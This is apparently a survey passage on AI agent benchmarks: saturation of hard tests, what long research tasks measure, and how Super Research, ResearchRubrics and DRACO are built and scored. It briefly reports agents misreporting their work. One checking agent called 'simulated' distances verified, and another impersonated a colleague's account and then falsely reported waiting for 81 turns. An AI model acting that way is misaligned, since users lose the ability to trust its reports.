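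Raising the pass mark on an existing test is a poor substitute for building a harder one. On two benchmarks, it mostly produced a floor effect, with scores bunched at or near zero. When the pass mark on ALE-Bench was set at the contest winner's result, the newer models fell into two groups, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every contest. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of ordinary digital work, shows a milder version of the problem. Raising its pass mark from 75% to 95% cut the share of runs that passed from 53.9% to 7.4%, and two systems passed nothing. The ranking of systems at 75% correlated at 0.94 or more with the ranking at the benchmark's usual mark of 85%, but at 95% the correlation fell to 0.87.

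The broader claim, that pass/fail scoring causes the ties more than easy tasks do, is harder to accept. The evidence for the cap comes mainly from ALE-Bench. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the leaders, and the graded score made them harder to tell apart. Dong and colleagues also raised the pass mark only on existing tasks, so their results don't show how well a new set of harder tasks would work.

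Many tasks also have no quantity to grade beyond pass or fail. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, 20% of the tasks check a quantity against a threshold, but samples from three other benchmarks contained no such tasks. BrowseComp probably has none either, because an answer such as the name of a television series is either right or wrong. An agent could find the answer with fewer searches, and resource use does separate some tied agents. Six of the leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by a factor of 7.3 in how much text their models typically processed per run. Reports do vary in quality, but no simple quantity measures it, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover work that needs a rubric.

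### What the alternatives leave out

Neither approach can show an ability that the old tasks don't require. CORE-Bench measures how well agents reproduce published results, so even careful analysis of it can't show whether they could design the study. Likewise, no new way of scoring BrowseComp would show whether an agent can weigh conflicting evidence in a long report.

This is a strong reply, but it supports using different tasks more than harder ones. A short report on two conflicting sources would test the missing skill without requiring 1,000 web pages. Extreme difficulty is justified only if the amount of material itself causes failures. An agent may handle two conflicting sources well but lose track of fifty, and OSWorld 2.0 makes a similar effect plausible for desktop work. At the top of the scale, harder tests and closer analysis therefore serve different purposes, and a developer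 who has the resources for both should probably use both.

Replacing a benchmark also makes old and new scores no longer comparable. Dong and colleagues checked the reports that seven companies published with 57 leading models and found that only about a third of the results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same company's previous leading model. Running a few older agents on the new test can help. With three such agents, the team put an old half and a harder half of ALE-Bench on a single scale, to within 1–3 points of the result from re-running every older model.

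### How long does a harder test last?

ARC-AGI-3 saturated in six months. The best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, while OpenAI listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%.

The scaffold made a large difference here too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The test can still measure improvement in the standard scaffold, but has almost no room left to do so in the other set-up.

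ARC Prize had expected people to keep solving unfamiliar games in fewer actions than AI agents, but Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. An agent could still use fewer actions than Astra, so scoring the games by an open-ended count of actions, similar to Dong and colleagues' graded score, might keep them useful for longer.

FrontierMath Tier 4 seems to have lasted somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the test, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six problems, or 13%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of its 48 problems, but that access doesn't explain the result, because five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved across two runs were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

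These two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and that Tier 4 now has 43 problems. If many of the errors affected the reference answers in Tier 4, a flawless system would have scored well below 97.6% on the old version. That would have been hard to notice while the best models were solving 13%. The difficulty of the problems in a very hard test also makes the test hard to check.

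OSWorld 2.0 needs the most care because its launch score and its later score measure different things. The best score at launch in June 2026, 20.6%, is the share of tasks that the agent completed in full. The 72.6% that OpenAI was reporting by September is a partial score, which Epoch AI describes as the average fraction of each task's checkpoints that an agent satisfies. An agent that gets 100%, 90%, 80% and 30% on four tasks has a partial score of 75%, but it has completed only 25% of the tasks in full. OpenAI also used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work offline, which *RSIAgent* (2026) counts as 82 of the 108.

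The partial score at launch was 54.8%, so the rise to 72.6% is much smaller than it first appears. The best source for strict scores is *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. In early December it listed Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings, at 44.3% and 31.4%, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev identifies the lower figure as Snorkel's own run. Steel.dev also gives a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run.

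| Test and score | Early best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro, old version) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected version) |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | 20.6% (June 2026) | 31.4% or 44.3% (December 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial | 54.8% (June 2026) | 68.3% or 77.7% (December 2026) |

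A low starting score did not keep ARC-AGI-3 useful for long. For its first months it could not rank the leading models, and then a single new model got most of the way to the maximum score. OSWorld 2.0 started with higher scores and has lasted better so far. Its strict scores have moved closer to 50%, so its tasks probably distinguish between the best agents better now than they did at launch.

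## What do long research tasks measure beyond finding facts?

Suppose a town council asks a deep research agent whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The agent has to split the question into parts, such as purchase price, winter range and available grants. It must remember what it learns across dozens of pages, and notice if it has copied the price of the wrong model. It may have to choose between a manufacturer's range figure and a lower one from an independent test. It also has to decide when it knows enough. Then it must work out a recommendation for this town, because no web page contains one.

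A single score for the finished report mixes all these abilities, so the council can't tell from a low score which one failed. A few experiments come closer to separating them by changing one part of the task and keeping most of it fixed.

### Splitting the question

Such experiments are difficult on the live web, where pages change and search engines don't disclose how they rank results. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues therefore took 830 of BrowseComp's questions and gave agents a fixed collection of 100,195 documents to search. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the collection contains the evidence for each question, which averages about six documents. Most of the other documents are included to distract the agents. Researchers can now change the search tool while keeping the same model, or the reverse.

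One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another holds a doctorate. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*, and the evidence is spread across the abstract and two authors' profiles.

Chen and colleagues first submitted each question as a single search. With BM25, a long-established method that matches keywords, the top 100 results contained only 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 used the same tool but wrote about 23 shorter searches per question and received five results from each. It found 61.7% of the evidence documents in roughly the same total number of results. GPT-5 could also use what one search found to write the next, so splitting the question doesn't explain all of the gain.

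A newer search tool, which compares meanings as well as words, found 47.7% of the evidence when the whole question was used as the search and 79.0% when GPT-5 wrote the searches. A good search tool therefore partly makes up for an agent's failure to split a question into smaller searches. The newer tool also raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and GPT-4.1's from 14.6% to 35.4%.

Changing the model made an even larger difference. With the better search tool, Qwen3-32B answered 10.4% of the questions correctly and searched less than once per question on average. GPT-5's lead probably comes partly from memory, because it answered 26.2% of the questions correctly without search.

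### Keeping track of the findings

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, found that search results and web pages made up more than 85% of the model's context by the end of a long search. As a crude remedy, they had the scaffold keep the results of the five most recent turns and replace older ones with a placeholder. The agent could still see its earlier reasoning and reopen any page.

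| Model and test | Accuracy with old pages kept | Accuracy with old pages removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, xBench-DeepSearch | 70.0% | 78.0% | +8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 |

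Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well a model can already ignore clutter. A middling model with a good search tool retrieves the evidence but can't pick it out, so removing old pages helps. For a stronger model, removing them takes away evidence it would have used. For GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus, removing pages rescued many answers but spoiled about as many, so the overall result barely changed.

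The evidence that removing old pages does harm is weaker than the evidence that it helps. Tongyi-DeepResearch loses about nine questions out of 830. The percentages for GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools, are consistent with a test of 103 questions, so the loss there is about five answers. Still, the gains vary so much that a shared scaffold would favor some models over others. If every agent removed old pages, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would look much closer to the leaders than it does when every page is kept, with no change to the model itself.

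### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 100-step task with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.90. At 99% per step, the probability falls to about 0.37. A short test could easily miss the difference of 0.9 points per step, but over 100 steps it grows to more than 50 points.

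Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task an agent can manage. If it gets each step right with probability p, the length at which its chance of success falls to s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The task length H at which an agent has an even chance of success is 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

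Repairing errors helps in the same way. If the agent that gets 99% of its steps right catches and fixes 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps leave a lasting mistake. Its chance of success over 100 steps then rises from about 37% to 0.998^100, or about 82%, even though it makes errors just as often.

*The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls this kind of calculation the "textbook picture". The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that every step is necessary. The repair calculation also assumes that the agent is equally likely to catch any error. None of these assumptions fully holds for research tasks.

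Agents succeed more often than the formula predicts because many steps in a search aren't necessary. A bad query does little harm if the next one finds the fact it missed, and GPT-5 answered 70.1% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly while missing a fifth of the evidence documents. But the errors an agent fails to catch are probably hard to see. If it never notices that it has confused two people with the same name, checking its work more often won't help.

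Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning, it was almost always right on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns.

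The team then altered the record of earlier turns to make a chosen share of the model's past answers wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as that share rose, which shows that earlier errors made new ones more likely. This happened even in models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the record was correct. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

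Errors still cluster in realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

The two studies are compatible because a wrong running total doesn't make the next addition harder, but an agent that identifies the wrong prizewinner will go on to look up the wrong birthplace. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a 2026 study of how agents fail, describes results of this sort as "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". Some of the clustering is probably due to differences in difficulty, since hard tasks would have more errors even if no error caused another.

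At the software engineering rates, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, only 25% of runs of 28 steps, the average length, would be flawless. With clustering, 43% would be flawless, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The independent model therefore underestimates both how often an agent finishes without an error and how many errors the other runs contain.

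### Noticing and repairing errors

The 80% repair rate in the calculation was generous. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake in only 30.5% of cases. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the mistake. With a 30.5% chance of recovery, the agent in the 100-step example would succeed about 56% of the time instead of 82%.

How well agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on whether their environment reveals them. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, largely because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Web research is probably closer to computer use, since an agent that believes an outdated page gets no error message.

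*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that require web searches. In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on that evidence. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

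These figures don't show how often agents generally ignore contrary evidence, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded. A language model also did the labelling, and no human checked its judgments about evidence. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but no response in any of the 95 runs fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had led to it.

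### Sources that disagree

For the bus report, a page from 2019 might give a price that a newer page contradicts. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) builds this difficulty into 100 report-writing tasks. Each task comes with a user's files and a separate collection of web pages. Some pages contain the evidence the agent needs, others are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate, and the rest cover related topics but don't help.

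Removing the misleading pages from 20 of the tasks significantly improved every model's score. This is reasonable evidence that agents have trouble with bad sources, but it doesn't isolate the ability to weigh one source against another. The misleading pages came from the same searches as the good ones, so removing them also made the good ones easier to find. A cleaner test would give the agent a good page and a misleading one and record which one it relied on.

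Some systems explicitly handle disagreement between sources. In *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating agent keeps a graph of claims and evidence, with links for support and contradiction. If two sources disagree, it starts another search to resolve the conflict. Adding this coordinator to a single searching agent raised scores by an average of 5.5 points across eight tests. But the coordinator also rewrites the question, looks for gaps and decides when to stop, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these functions from that of handling conflicts.

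### Knowing when to stop

A research agent has to judge when to stop searching, because it may accept the first plausible answer if it stops too early but must eventually give an answer. BrowseComp-Plus measures this judgment indirectly by having agents state how confident they are in each answer. The calibration error is the typical gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

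With the better search tool, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same accuracy, at 35.4% and 36.1%, but their calibration errors were 54.7% and 12.8%. Opus 4's confidence was a much better guide to whether its answer was correct, a difference that a ranking by accuracy would not show.

Agents also fail to recognise good answers they have already found. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct answer appeared somewhere in the record in 58% of the BrowseComp cases that GPT-5 got wrong. The figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a name can turn up in a long list without any reason to pick it. But it still suggests that more searching wouldn't have fixed many of these failures.

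The team's own system, a group of agents that share a notice board, is meant to wait to answer until two reviewers who have seen different evidence have both confirmed the candidate and another agent has looked for alternatives. Removing these checks lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by 5.9 points.

The system also keeps some agents from reading the board while they search. Without this restriction, groups stuck with a wrong first candidate in 32.2% of runs, compared with 22.3% with it, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The agents did worse with more information, apparently because they began building on an early guess before anyone had tested it.

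### A conclusion that no page states

BrowseComp barely tests the ability to combine clues. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the clues, since combining them is fairly easy even for a model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

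DR³-Eval demands more of an agent because Xie and colleagues kept a task only if its answer depended on both the user's files and particular web pages, and if an ordinary search didn't directly return the main claims. Of 280 candidate tasks, 100 passed these and other checks. The bus question could qualify if the council supplied its route lengths. A web page might give a bus's winter range, and the agent would have to compare that with the route lengths to work out which routes the bus could serve.

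The score on a task that requires a conclusion doesn't necessarily measure the quality of that conclusion, because an agent can lose points well before reaching it. The team therefore analysed 100 reports from each of five models and sorted the causes of failure into three groups: missing key information, reasoning badly about information the agent had, and inventing content that the sources didn't support. The last, usually called hallucination, was the main cause for most models.

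With the smaller page collections, GPT-4.1's reports met 83.0% of the items on a checklist of instructions, but their sources supported only 56.4% of the claims. A reader who checked only whether the reports covered everything would have been fairly satisfied and could have been misled by the unsupported claims.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is using evidence consistently, not just obtaining it. This seems right for GPT-4.1 but is less clear for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model. Its claims were 87.0% accurate, but its reports fully covered only 55.3% of the key points from the web pages. It either failed to find the rest or left them out.

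### Getting the parts right and the whole wrong

*BrowseComp-V³*, a 2026 benchmark of 300 questions that mix text and images, scores the parts of a task separately. Experts listed the sub-goals that each question requires, such as identifying a building in a photograph. GPT-5.2 Thinking achieved 66.1% of the sub-goals but answered only 39.1% of the questions correctly. People achieved 82.9% of the sub-goals and answered 68.0% of the questions correctly.

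Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the gap between how often agents achieve individual sub-goals and how often they complete whole questions, although the designers attribute it to agents losing logical consistency over long sequences. If every question had two independent sub-goals, an agent that achieved each 66.1% of the time would complete both only 43.7% of the time, and with three it would complete them all 28.9% of the time. People also show a gap for this reason.

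Gemini 3 Pro achieved 62.4% of the sub-goals, almost as many as GPT-5.2 Thinking, but answered only 22.9% of the questions correctly. Either the sub-goals it missed were spread over more questions, or it more often achieved all of a question's sub-goals and still gave a wrong answer. An average over sub-goals would not show this difference between the agents. Each ran in its own company's web product, so the difference may come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

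The results also depend on how well a model reads images. Misreading or failing to find something in a picture was the most common problem in the failures the designers analysed. Long-range planning became the main limit only for the stronger commercial models, which made fewer of these mistakes.

### Why longer doesn't mean harder

A task can be very long and require almost no thought. In a second version of the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up many numbers in a single reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. The test clearly separates the two models, but it measures endurance at simple addition.

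An agent can also take many steps because it is failing, so a high step count doesn't necessarily mean that a task is demanding. Wang and colleagues distinguish the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes, since repeated mistakes can turn 20 steps into 80. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

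Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues removed old pages from GPT-OSS-120B's memory, the agent made about 69 more tool calls per question on BrowseComp-Plus, even though the questions were no harder. Its accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

The step limit also affects scores. On BrowseComp-V³, allowing more turns raised scores substantially. In DR³-Eval, reports based on Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 21.0% of the necessary sources when its search agent had one turn, 51.0% when it had five, and 48.1% when it had seven, so extra turns beyond five did not help this model. With a limit of one turn, the score mostly reflects the limit rather than the agent's ability.

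Long research tasks also measure the scaffold, which made a large difference to GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench. Zhang and colleagues built a scaffold that beat the best published BrowseComp-Plus results for three models by 11 to 13 points, with the same search tools and before they removed any old pages. Yoon and colleagues tested two multi-agent designs with the same model, tools and limits, and one scored 82.6% and the other 70.6%.

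A scaffold can itself supply a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs in one public collection. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the collection, 21 of those failures are labeled as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator.

Researchers can separate length from difficulty by adding pages without changing the question. DR³-Eval keeps the useful pages the same and increases the whole collection from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's coverage of key points from the web fell from 55.3% to 41.8%, while the judge's score for the depth of its analysis barely changed, from 70.7 to 72.0. The extra pages made the evidence harder to find but didn't change the analysis the task required. Similarly, the 1,000 web pages behind a Super Research task indicate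 a demanding search, but any difficulty in the reasoning has to come from the questions.

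## How is a ceiling-level test built and scored?

BrowseComp's writers started with an answer and built a question around it. That method doesn't suit a test of long reports on disputed questions, which may have no agreed answer. For *Super Research*, which a team at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group released in March 2026, AI agents first investigated each question at great length, and models and experts then turned the findings into an answer key. A tested agent's score depends largely on how much of that key its report reproduces.

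### Drafting the questions

Super Research has 300 questions in ten domains, including finance, medicine, tourism and the arts. One asks how digital health programmes for people with type 2 diabetes combine "clinical HbA1c monitoring" with remote coaching to help patients keep up healthier habits. HbA1c is a blood test result that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Another question asks how ballet choreography explores geometry and mechanical balance.

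By the designers' own account, language models drafted the questions and experts screened them, although the designers call the questions "expert-written". They instructed the drafting model to act as a senior scientist proposing research programmes and to exclude how-to guides, questions that a single search could answer, and most topics on which experts already agree. A panel of doctoral candidates and industry experts led the selection and favoured questions with conflicting evidence or unresolved scientific disputes.

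Screening removes bad questions, but the experts can still choose only from those the model supplies. *ResearchRubrics* raises a similar concern about grading criteria that a model writes and people only review, because reviewers may stay close to the model's draft.

### Researching the answer in advance

A planning agent splits each question into phases and chapters, which should cover the topic without overlapping, and proposes three to five searches for each chapter. A research agent then investigates one chapter at a time. It can see the findings from earlier chapters and is instructed to build on them without repeating them. Another agent condenses each finished section into two or three sentences, so that the writer of the next section can continue from there.

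The agents took about 100 steps and read about 600 web pages for an average question. The largest tasks took more than 140 steps and 1,200 pages, so the often-cited figure of 1,000 pages applies only to the benchmark's larger tasks. For comparison, the designers put DeepResearch Bench at 10–20 steps and about 110 pages.

These counts measure how much work the reference pipeline did, which may be far more than a good answer needs. The ballet question doesn't require 600 pages, and a dance scholar might answer it well from a few dozen. A planner that wrote twice as many chapters would roughly double the count without making the question harder.

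The designers could have found the least effort a good answer needs by removing pages from the collection and checking when the answer got worse. Without such a check, the figures are best read as a sign of how broad the questions are.

### Turning the findings into a graph

Super Research's reference answer is a research graph, a network of facts, insights and conclusions joined by links of support. Building it takes several steps:

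1. A model breaks the chapters into single facts and ties each one to the web address it came from.
2. Models and experts pick out the insights, which are statements that explain or interpret the facts. The model's instructions tell it to reject plain descriptions of data.
3. A model links each finding to the evidence it rests on, either in the same step of the research or in an earlier one.
4. A model looks for places where at least three separate findings point to one larger truth. It writes 5 to 15 of these global conclusions in a pass and lists the findings that support each one.

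A sample report from the project, on anti-inflammatory painkillers modified to be gentler on the gut, shows how the layers fit together. One fact is that ulcer rates fell from 42% to 2.5% in a mid-stage trial of one such drug, otenaproxesul. Another is that liver enzymes rose to more than five times the normal limit, a warning sign of liver damage. The conclusion is that the redesign moved the drugs' toxicity from the stomach to the liver.

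The graphs can be large. One in the designers' web tool has 551 nodes (facts, insights and conclusions).

The pipeline also produces a reference report and an exam. A model writes one multiple-choice, true-or-false, or fill-in-the-blank question for each step of the research. Each question must include any names and dates it depends on, because whoever takes the exam won't see the reference report. Experts can correct or add questions in an editing tool before grading begins.

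This design lets developers grade answers to open-ended questions in detail, by checking which facts an agent missed and whether it drew the expected conclusions from the ones it found. But AI agents produced the answer key, and a competent researcher might draw different conclusions from the same pages.

### Measuring coverage

To grade a report, an LLM judge decides which nodes of the graph appear in it. The designers don't count every node equally. A fact has a weight of 1, and any other node v has the weight

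w(v) = 1 + the largest weight among the nodes that support v.

An insight that rests directly on facts therefore has a weight of 2, and a conclusion drawn from such insights has a weight of 3. The number of supporting facts makes no difference, so an insight drawn from twenty facts weighs the same as one drawn from two. Depth-weighted coverage is

coverage = 100 × (total weight of the nodes in the report) / (total weight of all nodes).

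Suppose the graph for the town council's question about electric buses has four facts: the bus's winter range, the length of the longest route, the extra price of an electric bus, and the size of a grant. The first two support the insight that the buses can serve every route in winter. The other two support the insight that the grant covers the extra price. Together the insights support the conclusion that the town should switch. The weights total 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 = 11.

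A report that gives the first three facts and the insight about routes scores (3 + 2)/11, or 45%. It contains four of the seven nodes, so plain counting would give it 57%. The weighted score is 12 points lower because most of those four nodes are at the bottom of the graph.

### Checking that conclusions have support

Coverage alone would reward a report that guesses the conclusion. The logical consistency score therefore counts a conclusion only if the report also contains an unbroken chain of support from it down to at least one fact. Its formula is

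logical consistency = 100 × (supported conclusions / stated conclusions) × (stated conclusions / all conclusions).

If the graph has ten conclusions and a report states four of them, three with support, the score is 100 × 3/4 × 4/10 = 30. The designers add a tiny constant to the first denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a report states no conclusions. Apart from that constant, the number of stated conclusions cancels out, so the score is the percentage of reference conclusions that the report both states and supports.

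The measures can rank the same reports very differently. Here are three possible reports on the bus question.

| What the report contains | Plain count | Coverage | Logical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three facts and the insight about routes | 57% | 45% | 0% |
| Both insights and the conclusion, but no facts | 43% | 64% | 0% |
| The winter range, the insight about routes and the conclusion | 43% | 55% | 100% |

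The report with no facts has the highest coverage of the three, which shows why the designers needed a second measure. The last report never mentions money but still gets full marks for logical consistency, because one chain down to one fact is enough for a full score.

### Usefulness, balance and citations

The exam measures what the designers call report utility. A model reads only the agent's report and answers the N exam questions from it, and an LLM judge compares the answers with the key:

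utility = 100 × (questions answered correctly) / N.

A report that covers a topic only in general terms can do badly on the exam, since answering a question about a particular trial requires that trial's result. The model taking the exam is supposed to ignore anything it knows from training. Otherwise a weak report could score well because the model already knew the answers.

Objectivity is a measure of whether a report represents a dispute as the evidence does. For each disputed topic, the designers set out a thesis A and an antithesis B, each with a reference level of support from 0 to 10 that comes from the graph. A grader then scores how strongly the agent's report supports each side. If S_A and S_B are the report's levels and G_A and G_B are the reference levels, then

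E = |S_A − G_A| + |S_B − G_B|

objectivity = max(0, 100 − 5E).

In an example from the designers' instructions, supporters of an environmental scheme credit it with a 30% reduction, while critics point to a 10% rise in total emissions. The reference levels are 6 for the supporters and 5 for the critics. A report rated 9 and 2 has an error of 3 + 3 = 6 and scores 70. An even-handed report loses points when the reference levels are lopsided.

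The remaining measures are diagnostics of how a report uses its sources, and lower values are better for both. Source dominance rises when a few sources account for most of the citations. If n is the number of sources and pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

source dominance = 100 × (1 − H / log₂ n).

H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. A report that cites four sources equally often has a source dominance of 0. If one of the four gets seven of ten citations and the others get one each, the source dominance is 32. The formula is undefined for a report with a single source, since log₂ 1 is zero.

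Narrative monopolization shows whether one source runs through the whole report. It is the largest share of sections in which any one source appears:

monopolization = 100 × max(kᵢ / K),

where kᵢ is the number of sections that cite source i and K is the number of sections. If a report has eight sections and cites the same article in six of them, the value is 75. A report can cite its sources equally often and still score badly here, for example if it recycles the same three articles in every section.

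Unlike DeepResearch Bench's FACT score, neither diagnostic measures whether a cited page supports the claim next to it. The overall score excludes both diagnostics and is the plain average of coverage, logical consistency, utility and objectivity. The best agent at launch scored just under 29 overall.

### Grading with criteria that people wrote

With a rubric, graders can score a report without a complete reference answer. *ResearchRubrics* has 101 tasks with 20 to 43 criteria each. Building it took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per task. The task ideas came from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. One person drafted each task and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until they were satisfactory, and a third made the final changes.

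The designers use "expert" to mean a person with a strong background in science or technology who is good at designing and grading tasks, though not necessarily a specialist in the topic. These experts worked only on subjects they knew, but a rubric written by a non-specialist may still omit a point that a specialist would consider essential.

Each criterion has a weight w between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, mark mandatory criteria, and smaller ones mark optional extras. The judge gives each criterion a value m of 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so meeting it costs points. The score is

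S = Σ w·m / (sum of the positive weights).

One task asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. Three of its criteria assign +5 points for covering at least five areas of society, +3 for mentioning a law or policy response, and −4 for making sweeping claims without citations. If these were the whole rubric, a report that covered five areas, mentioned no law or policy response, and partly met the criterion for sweeping claims would score (5 − 2)/8, or 37.5%. Pass/fail grading counts a partial match as no match, so the same report would receive no penalty and score 5/8, or 62.5%.

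Negative criteria have an advantage over a research graph because a rubric writer who foresees a false statement can attach a large penalty to it. In Super Research, a false statement with no counterpart in the graph doesn't lower coverage.

The team also tested how closely LLM judges agree with people. Nine annotators graded 303 reports, and the team compared their verdicts with the judges' using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Macro F1 was 0.72–0.76 for pass/fail grading and 0.53–0.57 for grading with partial credit. Some of this gap comes from the extra verdict, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and about 0.33 with three. The team concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating systems any better, and the three agents they tested ranked in the same order under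 both schemes.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Short examples, such as the name of a relevant law, raised it by one to four points, but when a language model rewrote the criteria with more qualifiers and examples, it fell by 15 to 22 points. The designers suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning or emphasis. The experiment covered only rubrics, but it gives reason for caution about any answer key that a model has elaborated, including a research graph.

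A rubric score is the percentage of criteria met, so by itself it is weak evidence of how hard the research was. A hard task can produce high scores if its rubric is lenient. In ResearchRubrics, Google's agent scored 71.9% on tasks that need a single step of reasoning and 66.1% on tasks that need four or more dependent steps, a difference of only 5.8 percentage points.

### Keeping a rubric difficult

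Perplexity's *DRACO* (2026) used the company's own research agent to catch rubrics that were too lenient. After one expert had drafted a rubric and another had approved it, the agent attempted the task. If it scored above 90%, the task and rubric went back for revision. About 45% of the tasks failed this check.

The check keeps the test from starting out saturated, but the expert can raise the difficulty either by giving the agent a richer problem or by only adding finer details for the judge to look for. In the second case, a lower score doesn't mean the research became harder.

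DRACO's tasks come from real requests by Perplexity's users, unlike those in tests whose writers imagine what people might ask. The team sampled 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 that it classed as difficult because the user had reacted badly to an answer, for instance with a thumbs-down. This is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a user might also have been dissatisfied with a slow system or a badly formatted answer.

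Language models then removed personal information and rewrote the requests. One request was originally little more than a list of topics: the size of the industrial automation market, robot adoption, government initiatives, and lessons for a sales representative. The finished task covers Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, requires finding contracts that Siemens and ABB won in two named construction projects, and lists the official documents and news outlets to consult. After more filtering, people reviewed the remaining 100 tasks.

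The rewriting makes grading fairer, since the judge no longer has to guess what the user wanted. It also removes some of the agent's work. An agent given a vague request has to work out which country and which companies matter, but DRACO's finished task specifies both. The team acknowledges the risk of specifying tasks too tightly. Super Research's questions are loosely specified, and a short one about ballet leaves the agent to decide almost everything about scope.

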